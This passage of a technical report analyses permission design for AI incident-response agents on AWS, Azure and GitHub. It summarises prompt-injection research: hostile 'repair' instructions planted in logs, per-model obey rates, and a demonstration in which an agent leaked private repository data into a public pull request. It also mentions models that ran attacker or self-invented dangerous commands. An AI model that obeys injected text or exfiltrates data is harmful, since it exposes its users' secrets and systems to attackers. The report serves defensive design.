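In July, after AWS had added the Glue actions to the default policy, Takayama attached AdministratorAccess to the role and repeated the test. This time the agent found the database and the table, looked up where Athena would store the result and started the query. It checked for an answer 24 times. Athena ran for about 68.5 seconds and scanned about 6.25 GB of logs, but the query failed because Athena wasn't allowed to use `s3:PutObject`, the write permission needed to save the result. The agent could report that the table existed and was readable, but it never got the count.

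AdministratorAccess allows `s3:PutObject`, so the guardrail almost certainly blocked the write. AWS uses the same permission as an example of what the guardrail blocks. The test is good evidence that the guardrail works even when the role has no limits of its own. It also shows that blocking every write can prevent harmless tasks such as counting log lines, which changes nothing that a customer cares about.

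AWS could solve this by letting the agent write only to the bucket that holds query results, since a session policy can name a single bucket. Takayama doubts that AWS will add the permission. The August expansion didn't help, because ReadOnlyAccess doesn't allow writing files. The sandbox, in preview since July, may be a better option. The agent runs its own code there on an isolated machine, and AWS limits its requests to read-only operations. It could analyse the log files in the sandbox without saving anything in the customer's bucket.

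AWS had announced on 1 June that the agent would switch to Athena for stored logs larger than 1 GB if an ordinary log search timed out. Takayama made both requests in the chat, so the tests don't show whether the switch works during an investigation. A company with large logs should test the switch before an incident.

### How the AWS agent makes an approved change

Until August, the AWS agent's tools could make changes only by opening tickets and support cases, according to AWS's security page. On 25 August, AWS added directed actions, which are operations that an engineer explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that change something use temporary elevation, meaning the agent gets extra permissions for one approved operation or a short time. The alternative is standing access, where the agent holds the permissions all the time.

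A change goes through these steps:

1. An administrator registers a second role, the elevated role, for the AWS account and turns on agent actions. Both are off by default.
2. An engineer asks the agent to make a change, such as a repair that it proposed after an investigation.
3. The agent pauses and shows the operation. It resumes when the service receives a decision to approve or reject that particular request, a format set out in AWS's *ApprovalAction*.
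4. If the engineer approves, the service assumes the elevated role with a session policy that covers only the approved operation and resources.
5. AWS checks the operation against both the role and the session policy, and then carries it out. CloudTrail links the action to the person who approved it.

The elevated role therefore sets the maximum the agent can do, and the agent normally works with far fewer permissions. The policy AWS supplies for that role is very broad, though. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), from 23 June, listed ten actions, including changing a function's settings and modifying a database server. On 19 August, six days before releasing the feature, AWS replaced it with a version that allows every action outside nine services that manage identities, accounts and access, so on paper the role can delete every database in the account. The new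 version also allows a few actions from those nine services, nearly all of them reads.

AWS prevents this with further limits in the agent's own service. It can put an action in a session policy only if AWS has included that action in a list of supported ones. It also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and an engineer approves:

- It won't delete resources such as servers, storage buckets or tables. AWS wants people to do this with their own credentials.
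- It won't change permissions boundaries, which are caps that administrators set on roles, because those caps may apply to the agent itself.
- It won't perform an operation that uses `iam:PassRole`. Starting a server with a powerful role, for example, could let the agent act through the server with permissions that nobody had approved.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two deliberate faults. In the first, a missing firewall rule kept an application from reaching its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and proposed restoring the rule. The elevated role allowed this, but the service blocked it because adding firewall rules wasn't on AWS's list of allowed operations. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent requested approval to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

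These limits depend on AWS's software working as intended, and AWS can change the list of supported actions. A company can add its own limit by writing the elevated role's policy. The shop might allow only `lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration` on checkout's functions, and any other change would fail even after approval. This takes little work and protects the company if an engineer approves something by mistake, so it seems better than the supplied policy for most teams.

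An engineer's approval is only as reliable as the diagnosis it's based on. In the checkout example, the engineer approved a rollback that had no effect on the errors. A session policy would have kept the agent from changing anything else, but it couldn't have shown that the release wasn't the cause. In December, AWS added mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and can be stopped or rolled back, which at least gives the engineer a chance to notice that a repair isn't working.

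Changes outside AWS need separate limits. In November, AWS expanded directed actions for GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. An AWS session policy has no effect on a GitHub token, so the GitHub connection must already have every permission the agent will use there. Since September, a company has been able to create its own GitHub app for the agent and choose read-only or read and write access. If it chooses write access, the agent's connection keeps it between approved changes.

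### Azure SRE Agent's Reader and Privileged levels

Azure divides a company's systems into subscriptions, which contain resource groups. A resource group might hold everything for checkout, while its subscription also holds other teams' systems.

Azure SRE Agent has a managed identity, an account whose credentials Azure handles so that nobody has to store a password or key for it. Whoever creates the agent selects its resource groups and one of two permission levels, Reader or Privileged. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, Reader gives the agent roles for viewing the types of resource in those groups, while Privileged gives it contributor roles, which also allow changes. For example, if a group contains programs running on Azure Container Apps, a Privileged agent gets the Container App Contributor role.

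At both levels, the identity also receives four fixed roles:

| Role | Where it applies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Selected resource groups | Viewing resources and their properties |
| Log Analytics Reader | Selected resource groups | Searching logs |
| Monitoring Reader | Selected resource groups | Viewing metrics and other monitoring data |
| Monitoring Contributor | Whole subscription | Acknowledging and closing alerts; changing monitoring settings |

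The last role lets even a Reader-level agent make changes. If the shop ran on Azure and connected the agent only to checkout's resource group, the agent could still close an alert about the finance team's database, provided both were in the same subscription. It could also change the monitoring settings there. Either action could do real harm, because engineers often learn about faults from alerts.

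Microsoft assigns the role so that the agent can acknowledge and close alerts without further setup. That is reasonable for checkout's own alerts, but it doesn't explain why the agent needs the role across the whole subscription. A company that chooses Reader because it wants an agent that changes nothing should check this assignment first.

Administrators can add permissions to the managed identity one role at a time, but Microsoft says they can't remove individual permissions, only entire resource groups. If the shop found customer addresses in checkout's logs and wanted the agent to stop reading logs but keep reading metrics, it would have to remove the whole resource group and lose the metrics too. Microsoft doesn't say whether removing a group affects Monitoring Contributor, which applies to the subscription.

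For an agent that reads several resource groups, Microsoft suggests assigning the Reader role on the whole subscription instead of on each group. This is the easiest way to widen access, and it would have let the checkout agent see that the reporting job existed. But it would also have let the agent see every other resource in the subscription.

### How the Azure agent borrows an administrator's permissions

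Before Azure SRE Agent acts, it checks whether its managed identity has the necessary role. If so, it uses that identity. If not, it can ask to use an administrator's permissions through what Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. This is delegated access, in which the agent acts for a user with permissions derived from that user's.

In an example from Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, an engineer asks a Reader agent to change how many copies of an application run. Azure refuses the command because the agent's managed identity can't make changes. The agent reports the error and shows a button labelled "Grant permissions". If an administrator clicks it, the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials. When the managed identity already has the permission and only a person's consent is missing, the button is labelled "Approve action" instead. The different labels are useful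 because lending one's own permissions is a bigger decision than agreeing to a change.

Microsoft encrypts the administrator's token and stores it with the approval record. The agent normally goes back to its managed identity after the approved operation, but in a deep investigation it reuses the token for every operation in that task. The administrator therefore approves the first operation without knowing which others will follow. The token doesn't carry over to other tasks or sessions.

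An AWS session policy allows only the operation that the engineer has seen. Microsoft's prompt also shows a scope, but Microsoft doesn't say that the agent is limited to one operation. The Azure agent's extra permissions may therefore depend on who approves the prompt. An administrator who can change everything in the subscription would give the agent more access than one who manages only the checkout service.

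Microsoft applies the on-behalf-of flow to everything the agent does, so it can help with reading as well as writing. If the shop's agent tried to inspect the reporting job outside its resource group and got an authorisation error, it could ask an administrator for access during the investigation. In AWS, someone would have to edit the agent's role. The Azure agent wouldn't ask for access after an empty log search, because an empty search produces no error.

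#### Who can approve

Microsoft defines three roles for the agent's users. A Reader can view investigations, a Standard User can also chat with the agent and request actions, and an Administrator can approve those actions. In Microsoft's example, an engineer asks for a configuration fix and a manager approves it. Only an Administrator with a work or school account can let the agent use their permissions through the on-behalf-of flow.

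The separation may be weaker in a small team. Azure automatically makes whoever creates the agent its Administrator, and offers the same role to anyone who already has the Owner or Contributor role on the agent. An engineer who sets up the agent can therefore approve their own requests. AWS's process has the same weakness. In Takayama's test, one person both requested and approved the new route.

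An agent at the Privileged level can act without asking a person first, depending on its run mode, which the company sets for each response plan and scheduled task. Because the agent already has contributor roles, letting it act without asking gives it standing write access. A Reader agent that needs to repair something during an automatic response still has to wait for an Administrator.

### The two designs compared

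| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default reach | Every resource in each connected account, for the read actions in AWS's policy | Selected resource groups, plus Monitoring Contributor across the subscription |
| Writes included by default | Opening support cases; creating one role for Resource Explorer when set up from the Support Center | Closing alerts and changing monitoring settings across the subscription; at Privileged level, also changing resources in the selected groups |
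| Granularity of removal | Single actions, resources or regions, if the company replaces AWS's policy with its own | Whole resource groups |
| Elevation | A separate role, limited to the approved operation by a session policy | An administrator's permissions, for one operation or all operations in one deep investigation |
| Who approves | The engineer operating the agent | A user with the SRE Agent Administrator role |

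Azure's default read access fits the checkout investigation more closely, provided the shop has arranged its resource groups by application. AWS's agent can read far more by default, but the shop can replace the default policy with the short list from the last section. The shop can't narrow the Azure agent's read access in the same way within a resource group.

AWS has the safer default for writes. Its agent can open an unnecessary support case, which wastes someone's time, while Azure's can close another team's alert. When an agent needs elevated permissions, AWS limits the operation more tightly, while Azure is stricter about who may approve it. A company could get both restrictions on AWS by letting only senior engineers operate an agent with directed actions turned on and giving everyone else a separate Agent Space that can only investigate.

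## What an agent with read-only access can still expose or change

An agent that can only read data can still cause harm, even though it can't shut down a server or delete a table. The settings it reads may contain a password, and the logs may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead it. If the agent can also send data outside the company, the attacker may receive what the agent has read. Some agents that are meant to be read-only can also make changes, because the company has hidden the write tools but left the write permission in the agent's token.

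### Secrets in settings, code and logs

The shop's grant includes `lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration` so that the agent can check the checkout function's memory and time limits. According to AWS's *GetFunctionConfiguration*, the same call returns the function's environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts. Developers use them for settings such as a database's address, and sometimes for the database's password. If checkout's developers stored the password there, the agent receives it whenever it looks up the time limit, and the application passes the password on to the model's provider.

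AWS omits environment variables from CloudTrail, its audit log. This keeps passwords out of the log, but the shop can later see only that the agent read the settings, not which values it received.

AWS's *GetFunction*, a call with almost the same name, returns more. Its response includes the function's environment variables and a link, valid for ten minutes, for downloading its code. The shop's narrow policy doesn't allow this call, but the shorter pattern `lambda:Get*` would. An agent with that pattern and a tool for downloading files could read checkout's code without access to GitHub.

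An agent with GitHub's Contents permission can usually still find a key that a developer deleted from the code, because the old commits contain it. GitHub's MCP server also has tools for reading build logs and secret-scanning alerts, which flag possible keys or passwords in a repository. The alert tools are off by default, according to the server's README (GitHub, 2026). But a classic token with the `repo` scope already has permission to read the alerts, and a misled agent could use them to locate keys.

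Logs are the least predictable source of exposed sensitive data. A program that logs a failed request often includes whatever the customer sent, and customers sometimes type a password into the wrong field.

The shop can protect a password in the environment variables in two ways. It can encrypt the variables with its own key and give the agent no permission to use that key, so the agent gets an error instead of the values. But this also hides the ordinary settings, and one of those, such as a low limit on database connections, could be causing the fault. The developers can instead move the password to a secrets store and keep only the secret's name in the variable. This takes more work but leaves the useful settings readable, so it is better for a function that the agent will often investigate.

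#### What masking protects

A company can put a checkpoint between the agent and its log and ticket systems to remove or mask sensitive values in each response. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tested such a checkpoint in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), using four models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track tasks and support requests. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

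The study included 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, the checkpoint cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. The share of tasks they completed both usefully and safely still rose by 21.8 percentage points, after weighting for related tasks. Many of the successes without the checkpoint had evidently depended on data the agent should not have received.

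Masking works less reliably in logs than these figures suggest. The checkpoint can remove a whole named field from a ticket with certainty, but much of a log is free text, where it has to recognise a secret by its pattern. Millstone and colleagues describe this as best effort only. A pattern for AWS keys, for example, won't match a password in an ordinary sentence. In their tests, even removing data did not always protect it. Four answers contained an exact protected value that the model had reconstructed without ever receiving it, and in another trial an agent drew conclusions from the number of rows left after filtering. The team works at Redpanda Data, which runs its own production version of the checkpoint, so an independent test on real logs would be useful.

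### Instructions hidden in the data

Prompt injection is text that someone puts in data an agent will read so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Monitoring data is an easy place to put such text because outsiders write some of that data. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists file names, request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself, all of which the sender chooses and the cloud provider records unchanged. An attacker needs no account at the shop, because a failed request is often enough to put their words in its error log.

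#### The study of manipulated telemetry

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, measured how well this works against agents that handle incidents. The simulated attacker had no inside knowledge of the target and could use only its public website. The attacker's software sent the site faulty requests containing a false explanation for the resulting errors and a harmful "repair", such as going back to an insecure version of a program. The errors triggered an alert, and the agent read the attacker's text in the records while investigating.

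The team tested two agent designs, two models, three applications and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them. It succeeded in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o. The success rate fell to 82% on the hotel booking site, where the attacker's text could appear only in web addresses inside traces, and encoding garbled it.

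Pasquini and colleagues also tried cruder attacks using ten standard injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and none worked. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised the attack. The successful text resembled evidence about the fault, so it fitted the agent's task. That is probably also why two of the three prompt-injection detectors missed every attack and the third caught 15%.

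These agents could run commands, but the study counted an attack as successful if the agent merely proposed the harmful repair. Removing write access would therefore not have changed the result, although a person would have had to carry out the repair. The engineer in the checkout example rolled back a release because of a wrong diagnosis that nobody had planted. The agents in the study also made the false explanations more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the web server.

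The rate may be lower in practice. The applications had no real fault, so the only unusual records were those the attacker had caused. In a real incident, the agent would have to weigh the attacker's explanation against genuine evidence. Both models are also old now. A separate model judged whether each attack had succeeded, but the team checked 20 runs by hand and found no mistakes.

#### Newer models and an instruction not to act

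*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April, most of them newer. It placed 32 hostile texts in AWS logs, build output and error reports, and gave each agent tools for running commands. The test software intercepted those commands. One set of instructions said the agent could investigate and fix problems, while another told it to report its findings and not execute any fixes. The table shows how often each model tried to run the attacker's command word for word.

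| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The instruction helped a great deal, but it doesn't restrict a model's permissions, and Llama still tried the attacker's command in almost a third of trials. Shah recommends read-only tools because no model could have changed anything with them, whatever the logs contained.

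Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed the injection (0%), but the hostile text still seems to have influenced it. When allowed to fix problems, it pointed out the injection in 115 of 160 trials, and in 31 it tried a different dangerous command of its own. It tried none in 50 trials with harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the suspicious part of an attacker's command and ran the rest.

Detectors again gave little protection. Microsoft's detector caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts when they weren't in a log. Amazon's detector doesn't inspect the results of tool calls.

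*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on security logs, with 200 logs per condition. The model was much easier to mislead when it summarised the logs than when it classified them or recommended a response. This matters for read-only agents because they mainly produce summaries. Direct orders to the model failed in this test too.

#### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, which removes the attacker's text before the agent sees it:

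1. Before the agent goes into use, software sends a harmless marker word through every input on the company's website that it can find.
2. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider can write.
3. A language model drafts a template for each kind of record, showing which parts come from outsiders. The team recommends that a person check the templates.
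4. When the agent later requests records, the software replaces those parts with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one customer caused ten errors.

With this defence, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. The defence also had almost no effect on ordinary diagnosis, as an agent completed 18 of 36 benchmark runs without it and 17 with it.

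The benchmark is an easy test of this method, though, because its faults were a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on anything a customer typed. If checkout failed only for voucher codes containing an accent, the agent would see "Voucher#7" and couldn't detect the accent. The engineer could still find it in the original records, which remain available to people. The defence also misses inputs that the first step didn't test and records too irregular for a template.

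*Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes a milder measure, in which the software keeps the outsiders' text but limits its length, separates it from the provider's own fields and tells the model to treat it as data. The agent could then see the accent, but the protection would depend on the model following that instruction. Replacing the text by default and letting the engineer reveal a particular value seems better for the shop, because few faults depend on what a customer typed.

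### How reading becomes disclosure

An attacker who misleads an agent doesn't automatically receive the data it reads. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together make theft easy:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can influence.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data.

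Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, points out that loading an image is enough to serve as an outgoing channel, because the image's address can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks can also carry it. Read-only permission doesn't rule this out, because fetching a web page changes nothing in the shop's systems. An agent with read-only access to logs and a tool for opening web pages therefore meets all three conditions.

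#### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an agent can leak private data from a code system when it can also read text written by outsiders and publish its own. The security company set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to it through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can file a problem report, which GitHub calls an issue, in a public repository, and one issue contained hidden instructions. The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The disclosed details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

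The attack did not exploit a flaw in the MCP server. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because it was using the user's account. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

This was a single demonstration on an account made for the purpose, so it gives no success rate, and newer models may well resist that particular issue. But it shows that an attacker needs little, since one GitHub connection provided the private data, the hostile text and a way to send the data out.

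Data can also leak without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues observe that an agent may read a secret and later include it in an ordinary message. For instance, the shop's agent might quote a log line containing a customer's address as evidence in a public issue.

#### Which condition a company can remove

A diagnostic agent can hardly work without private data, because the logs are private. It also can't avoid untrusted content, because those logs contain text from outsiders. The company's best option is therefore to remove the agent's channel for sending data out. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such attacks in their own products this way.

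For the shop, this means giving the agent no general web tool, letting its machine connect only to the systems it investigates and the model's provider, and preventing the chat window from loading images from unknown addresses. The shop could also restrict the agent's output to a fixed form without links. Without web access, the agent couldn't read a software library's release notes or check whether the payment company has reported an outage, both of which are sensible steps when payments fail. A list of approved websites would restore some of this access. But the agent could still send data out through an approved site if it can post there, as the GitHub demonstration shows, so its tokens for those sites should be read-only.

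Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such rules, recommends letting an agent use only one repository per session. That would have stopped the attack it demonstrated, but it would also have kept the shop's agent from following the lock from checkout's code to the reporting job's code, unless the engineer started a new session and explained the findings again. A token that covers only the two private repositories would interfere less with the investigation. The agent could still read public issues, which takes no permission on GitHub, but it couldn't publish anything in public repositories.

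In December, GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode to its MCP server that reduces the untrusted content an agent reads. The server checks whether the person who wrote an item has push access, the right to change the repository's code. If they don't, the server returns an error for requests to read their issues or pull requests and omits their comments and reviews from results. Lockdown mode doesn't affect private repositories.

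Lockdown mode suits a company with public code, but it hides customers' bug reports from the agent, and customers are sometimes the first to describe a fault correctly. It also doesn't protect the agent from hostile text in Datadog. According to GitLab's 2026 advisories for the Github-Mcp-Server package, when several people shared one server over the network, the server used the first person's credentials for everyone's lockdown checks.

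To catch secrets before they leak, GitHub's hosted MCP server has also scanned tool calls for keys and passwords since August 2025, at first only where public repositories were involved (GitHub, 2025). This was a reasonable place to start, because leaks from public repositories do the most damage. But the scanner looks for credentials, so it would miss other private data, such as salaries. Willison is sceptical of filters in general because an attacker can keep trying, and a product that stops 95% of attacks will eventually let one through. The detector results in the previous studies were far below 95%.

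### Hidden tools and limited tokens

Whether an agent is read-only depends on where the company sets the limit. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which an administrator or engineer turns on when starting the server. In this mode, the server offers only tools that read, even if its configuration lists one that writes.

With the server in read-only mode, Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) sent it a request to create a repository, although that tool was no longer listed. The server replied that the tool was unknown, so the mode blocks write tools as well as hiding them from the model. The source code marks each tool as read-only or not, and the server removes those not marked read-only. A write tool marked read-only by mistake would remain available, so Classmethod recommends checking the version in use and adding a fine-grained token.

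The larger weakness is that read-only mode doesn't change the token's permissions. Coding agents can usually run commands on the engineer's machine, and the token is often stored there too. GitHub's README suggests keeping it in an environment variable or a local file, and notes that some applications require it in their configuration file. If an agent finds the token and the token allows writing, the agent can bypass the MCP server and make changes directly through GitHub's API.

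#### How the server filters tools by token

The server can also hide tools that a token has no permission to use. GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* explains that it does this only for classic personal access tokens. When it starts, it asks the API for the token's scopes and removes the tools that need others. The behaviour differs for each kind of token:

| Token | Tools that the server lists | What limits the agent |
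|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Those that match its scopes, plus tools for reading public repositories | The token's scopes |
| Fine-grained personal access token | All | The API refuses anything outside the token's permissions |
| OAuth token, on GitHub's hosted server | All | The server asks the user to approve a missing scope |
| GitHub App token | All | The API refuses anything outside the app's permissions |

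A classic token that can read private code can also delete files, because the `repo` scope covers both. If the agent's token lets it read checkout's code, filtering therefore leaves the delete tool on the list. Only read-only mode would remove the tool, and only from this server, so the token would still allow deletion elsewhere.

If the server can't determine a token's scopes, perhaps because of a network fault, it logs a warning and shows every tool instead of filtering them by scope. This doesn't give the agent any more access, because the API still rejects any request that the token doesn't allow. GitHub describes the filter as a way to reduce clutter and avoid errors.

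The list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do, and comparing lists can make the riskier agent look safer. Suppose one engineer at the shop uses a fine-grained token that can only read the checkout repository. Their agent's list includes tools for deleting files and creating repositories, but none of them would work. A colleague uses read-only mode with a classic token. That agent's list contains nothing dangerous, but the token allows changes to every repository the colleague can change.

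With OAuth step-up authorization, the agent's own calls can trigger a request for more access. If a malicious instruction in a log leads the agent to attempt a write, the engineer sees a permission request in the middle of an incident, and one hurried click grants the agent write access.

#### What the token limit costs

A fine-grained token takes longer to set up and can break other tools. In July, Classmethod found that with such a token, GitHub's command-line program failed to show pull requests in some companies' private repositories, although the MCP server displayed them correctly. A strict limit on writing can also block tasks that are effectively read-only, such as the AWS agent's Athena query, which had to save its result.

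These drawbacks are small compared with what a writable token exposes, so the shop should limit the token first. Read-only mode is still worth turning on because it stops the model from calling tools that would fail. To check that the token can't write, an engineer can bypass the MCP server and use the token to try to create an empty branch in the checkout repository through GitHub's API. If the branch appears, the agent has write access.

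## Why a task may have no single smallest set of permissions

Applying least privilege requires knowing which of two grants is smaller. This was easy in the checkout investigation, because each of the agent's questions had its own read-level permission. But vendors often accept any one of several permissions for the same operation. GitHub, for example, accepts either of two permissions for a request to list a project's collaborators. Each allows changes that the other doesn't, so neither is obviously smaller.

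### Reach, sufficiency and minimal grants

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares grants by the operations they allow. A task T is a set of operations, a grant G is a set of scopes, and M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows.

- The reach of a grant is every operation that at least one of its scopes allows: reach(G) = ⋃ M(s) over all s in G.
- A grant is sufficient if its reach contains the whole task: T ⊆ reach(G).
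- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a strictly smaller reach. In symbols, there is no sufficient H with reach(H) ⊂ reach(G).

"Smaller" here means contained in the other, not lower in number. Suppose a monitoring vendor has four operations and offers these three scopes:

| Scope | Read logs | Read traces | Mute alerts | Read finance reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout_manage` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
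| `company_read` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `company_admin` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that needs to read logs and traces could use any of the three scopes. `company_admin` isn't minimal, because each of the other two allows strictly less. Those two both allow reading logs and traces, but one also allows muting alerts and the other also allows reading finance reports. Both are minimal, because neither scope's permissions are a subset of the other's. Counting operations doesn't identify a smaller one either, since each scope allows three.

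The tie exists only because the vendor has no scope for logs and traces alone. If it added one, that scope would be contained in both of the others and would be the single smallest grant. Until then, both grants are minimal, and the definition of least privilege doesn't determine which one the agent should get.

### How often grants compete

Xu looked for such ties in two published permission tables. One links 919 permissions to the endpoints they open in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's Microsoft data, such as mail and user accounts. The other lists the scopes that Google accepts for each of 23,852 methods (single operations) in 517 APIs. About 46% of those methods accept more than one scope, and one accepts 73.

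Neither company publishes a list of real tasks, so Xu built tasks from the tables. On Graph, a task was a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. On Google, a task was all the methods for one kind of resource, if there were 2 to 25 of them. Xu also drew random groups of methods from the same Google API. A script then found every minimal grant for each task without using a language model.

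The results for Graph are separate for delegated access and app-only access, the two types that Microsoft distinguishes.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated by a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app-only | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated by a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, two random methods | 8,340 | 4.0% |
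| Google, three random methods | 8,340 | 3.7% |
| Google, five random methods | 8,340 | 3.4% |

Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes for each service. Many tasks also share the same tie. The 147 affected tasks for work accounts on Graph involve only 51 distinct sets of competing grants, and the 90 affected Google resource tasks involve 24, so a vendor could remove many ties by adding a few scopes. Xu considers this fix most realistic where one grant covers every service that the other covers but not every operation, which is true of between 41% and 67% of competing pairs.

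These rates describe the tables, but nobody knows how often working agents run into a tie. A company whose agents mostly use a few well-designed scopes might never see one. Microsoft's file doesn't record when an operation needs two permissions together, so Xu treats each listed permission as enough by itself. Some of the competing grants might therefore fail in practice. The tables also leave out limits to particular resources, such as a single repository, which Xu expects would create more ties. Neither table covers Datadog, GitHub or AWS, so the study doesn't measure how common ties are in the systems that the checkout agent used.

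Microsoft marks the permission it recommends as least privileged for each endpoint. Xu leaves these marks aside to study whether the operations alone determine an answer. A developer authorising a single call can sensibly follow the recommendation, but doing so for each call in a longer task doesn't necessarily give the smallest combination of permissions.

### A BigQuery scope that can write and a broader one meant for reading

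Suppose the finance team's reports run on BigQuery, Google's service for querying large datasets, and the agent needs basic information about the BigQuery projects. Xu finds two alternative scopes for this task. Google's *Class BigqueryService.ScopeConstants* describes `bigquery` as permission to view and manage data in BigQuery, and `cloud-platform.read-only` as permission to view data across Google's cloud services.

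| Measure of risk | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` | Smaller grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 | `bigquery` |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 | `bigquery` |

Oddly, the read-only scope allows 61 methods classified as writes. Some of these may be harmless, because Xu classifies methods mainly by their HTTP verb, the part of a request that distinguishes fetching from sending or deleting, and corrects for common exceptions. Excluding writes, `bigquery` allows 142 methods and the read-only scope allows 504.

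For a diagnostic agent, the choice depends on which risk worries the company more. With `bigquery`, a wrong diagnosis or an instruction hidden in a log could lead the agent to delete a table. With `cloud-platform.read-only`, the same hidden instruction could make it collect data from 27 services, which matters most if the agent can also send data out. If the shop has blocked it from doing so, the read-only scope seems better. That scope would also let the agent trace a fault into a neighbouring service, as it needed to when the reporting job locked the orders table.

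The shop may not have to choose, though. According to Google's *Method* page for `projects.list`, any one of four scopes is enough to make that call, including `bigquery.readonly`. Google lists the same four for `projects.getServiceAccount`, which also returns information about a project. `bigquery.readonly` is missing from Google's list of scope constants for programmers, and was probably missing from the machine-readable files that Xu used. If it allows only reading within BigQuery, it is smaller than both of the competing options and there is no tie. An engineer who finds a tie should check the vendor's reference pages before accepting either grant.

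The permissions of the account an agent uses also limit what it can do. Calling `projects.getServiceAccount`, for example, requires the permission `bigquery.jobs.create` on the project as well as a suitable scope. Most of the 144 writes in the `bigquery` scope would fail if the agent had its own account with few permissions, but would succeed if it used the credential of an engineer who manages BigQuery. The choice between the two scopes therefore matters much more when an agent runs on a personal credential.

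#### How often the measures disagree

Xu scored every competing pair on the three measures above and on whether each grant includes any administrative operation. At least two of the four measures ranked the two grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google's pairs. On Graph, the figure was 23.4% for work accounts and 15.7% for app-only access.

For most competing pairs, the measures don't conflict, and a person would probably find the choice easy. For example, an application can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. Neither grant contains the other, so both are minimal, but few security teams would hesitate to choose the smaller one. In the harder cases, as with BigQuery, the measures conflict. On Graph, an application that manages other applications' registrations can use either one permission that opens 243 endpoints, 153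 of which change something, or two permissions that together open 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change something.

### Why a privilege level rarely settles the choice

A simpler approach is to give each permission a number and choose the lowest. Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4. Benchmarks that test whether agents take more access than they need use similar scales, and some avoid ties by design. ToolPrivBench, for example, excluded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

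Microsoft's levels are equal for 67.4% of competing pairs of grants for work accounts and 74.4% for app-only access. But they are also equal for about 61% of pairs in which one grant plainly contains the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank to about three percentage points for app-only access and disappeared for work accounts. Microsoft's scale is too coarse for most comparisons, including those with a correct answer.

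Google publishes no levels for its permissions, so Xu rebuilt the five-step scale of another benchmark, FORTIS, from the methods' names and HTTP verbs. The three versions of this scale rated between 90.7% and 98.7% of Google's competing pairs equal. The version that uses only verbs rated almost the same share of pairs equal on Google (92.0%) as in Microsoft Graph's two main modes (92.0% and 89.0%). The high rate of ties on Google therefore comes mostly from the scale, not from Google's permissions.

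In one of Xu's examples, an application lists and creates permission grants on Graph. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` are both minimal for this task, but the first opens 355 endpoints and the second opens 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, which is defensible because either permission lets an application give others access, and that may be the most dangerous thing it could do. Still, someone who looks only at the level would miss the difference in endpoints.

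### How MiniScope computes a grant

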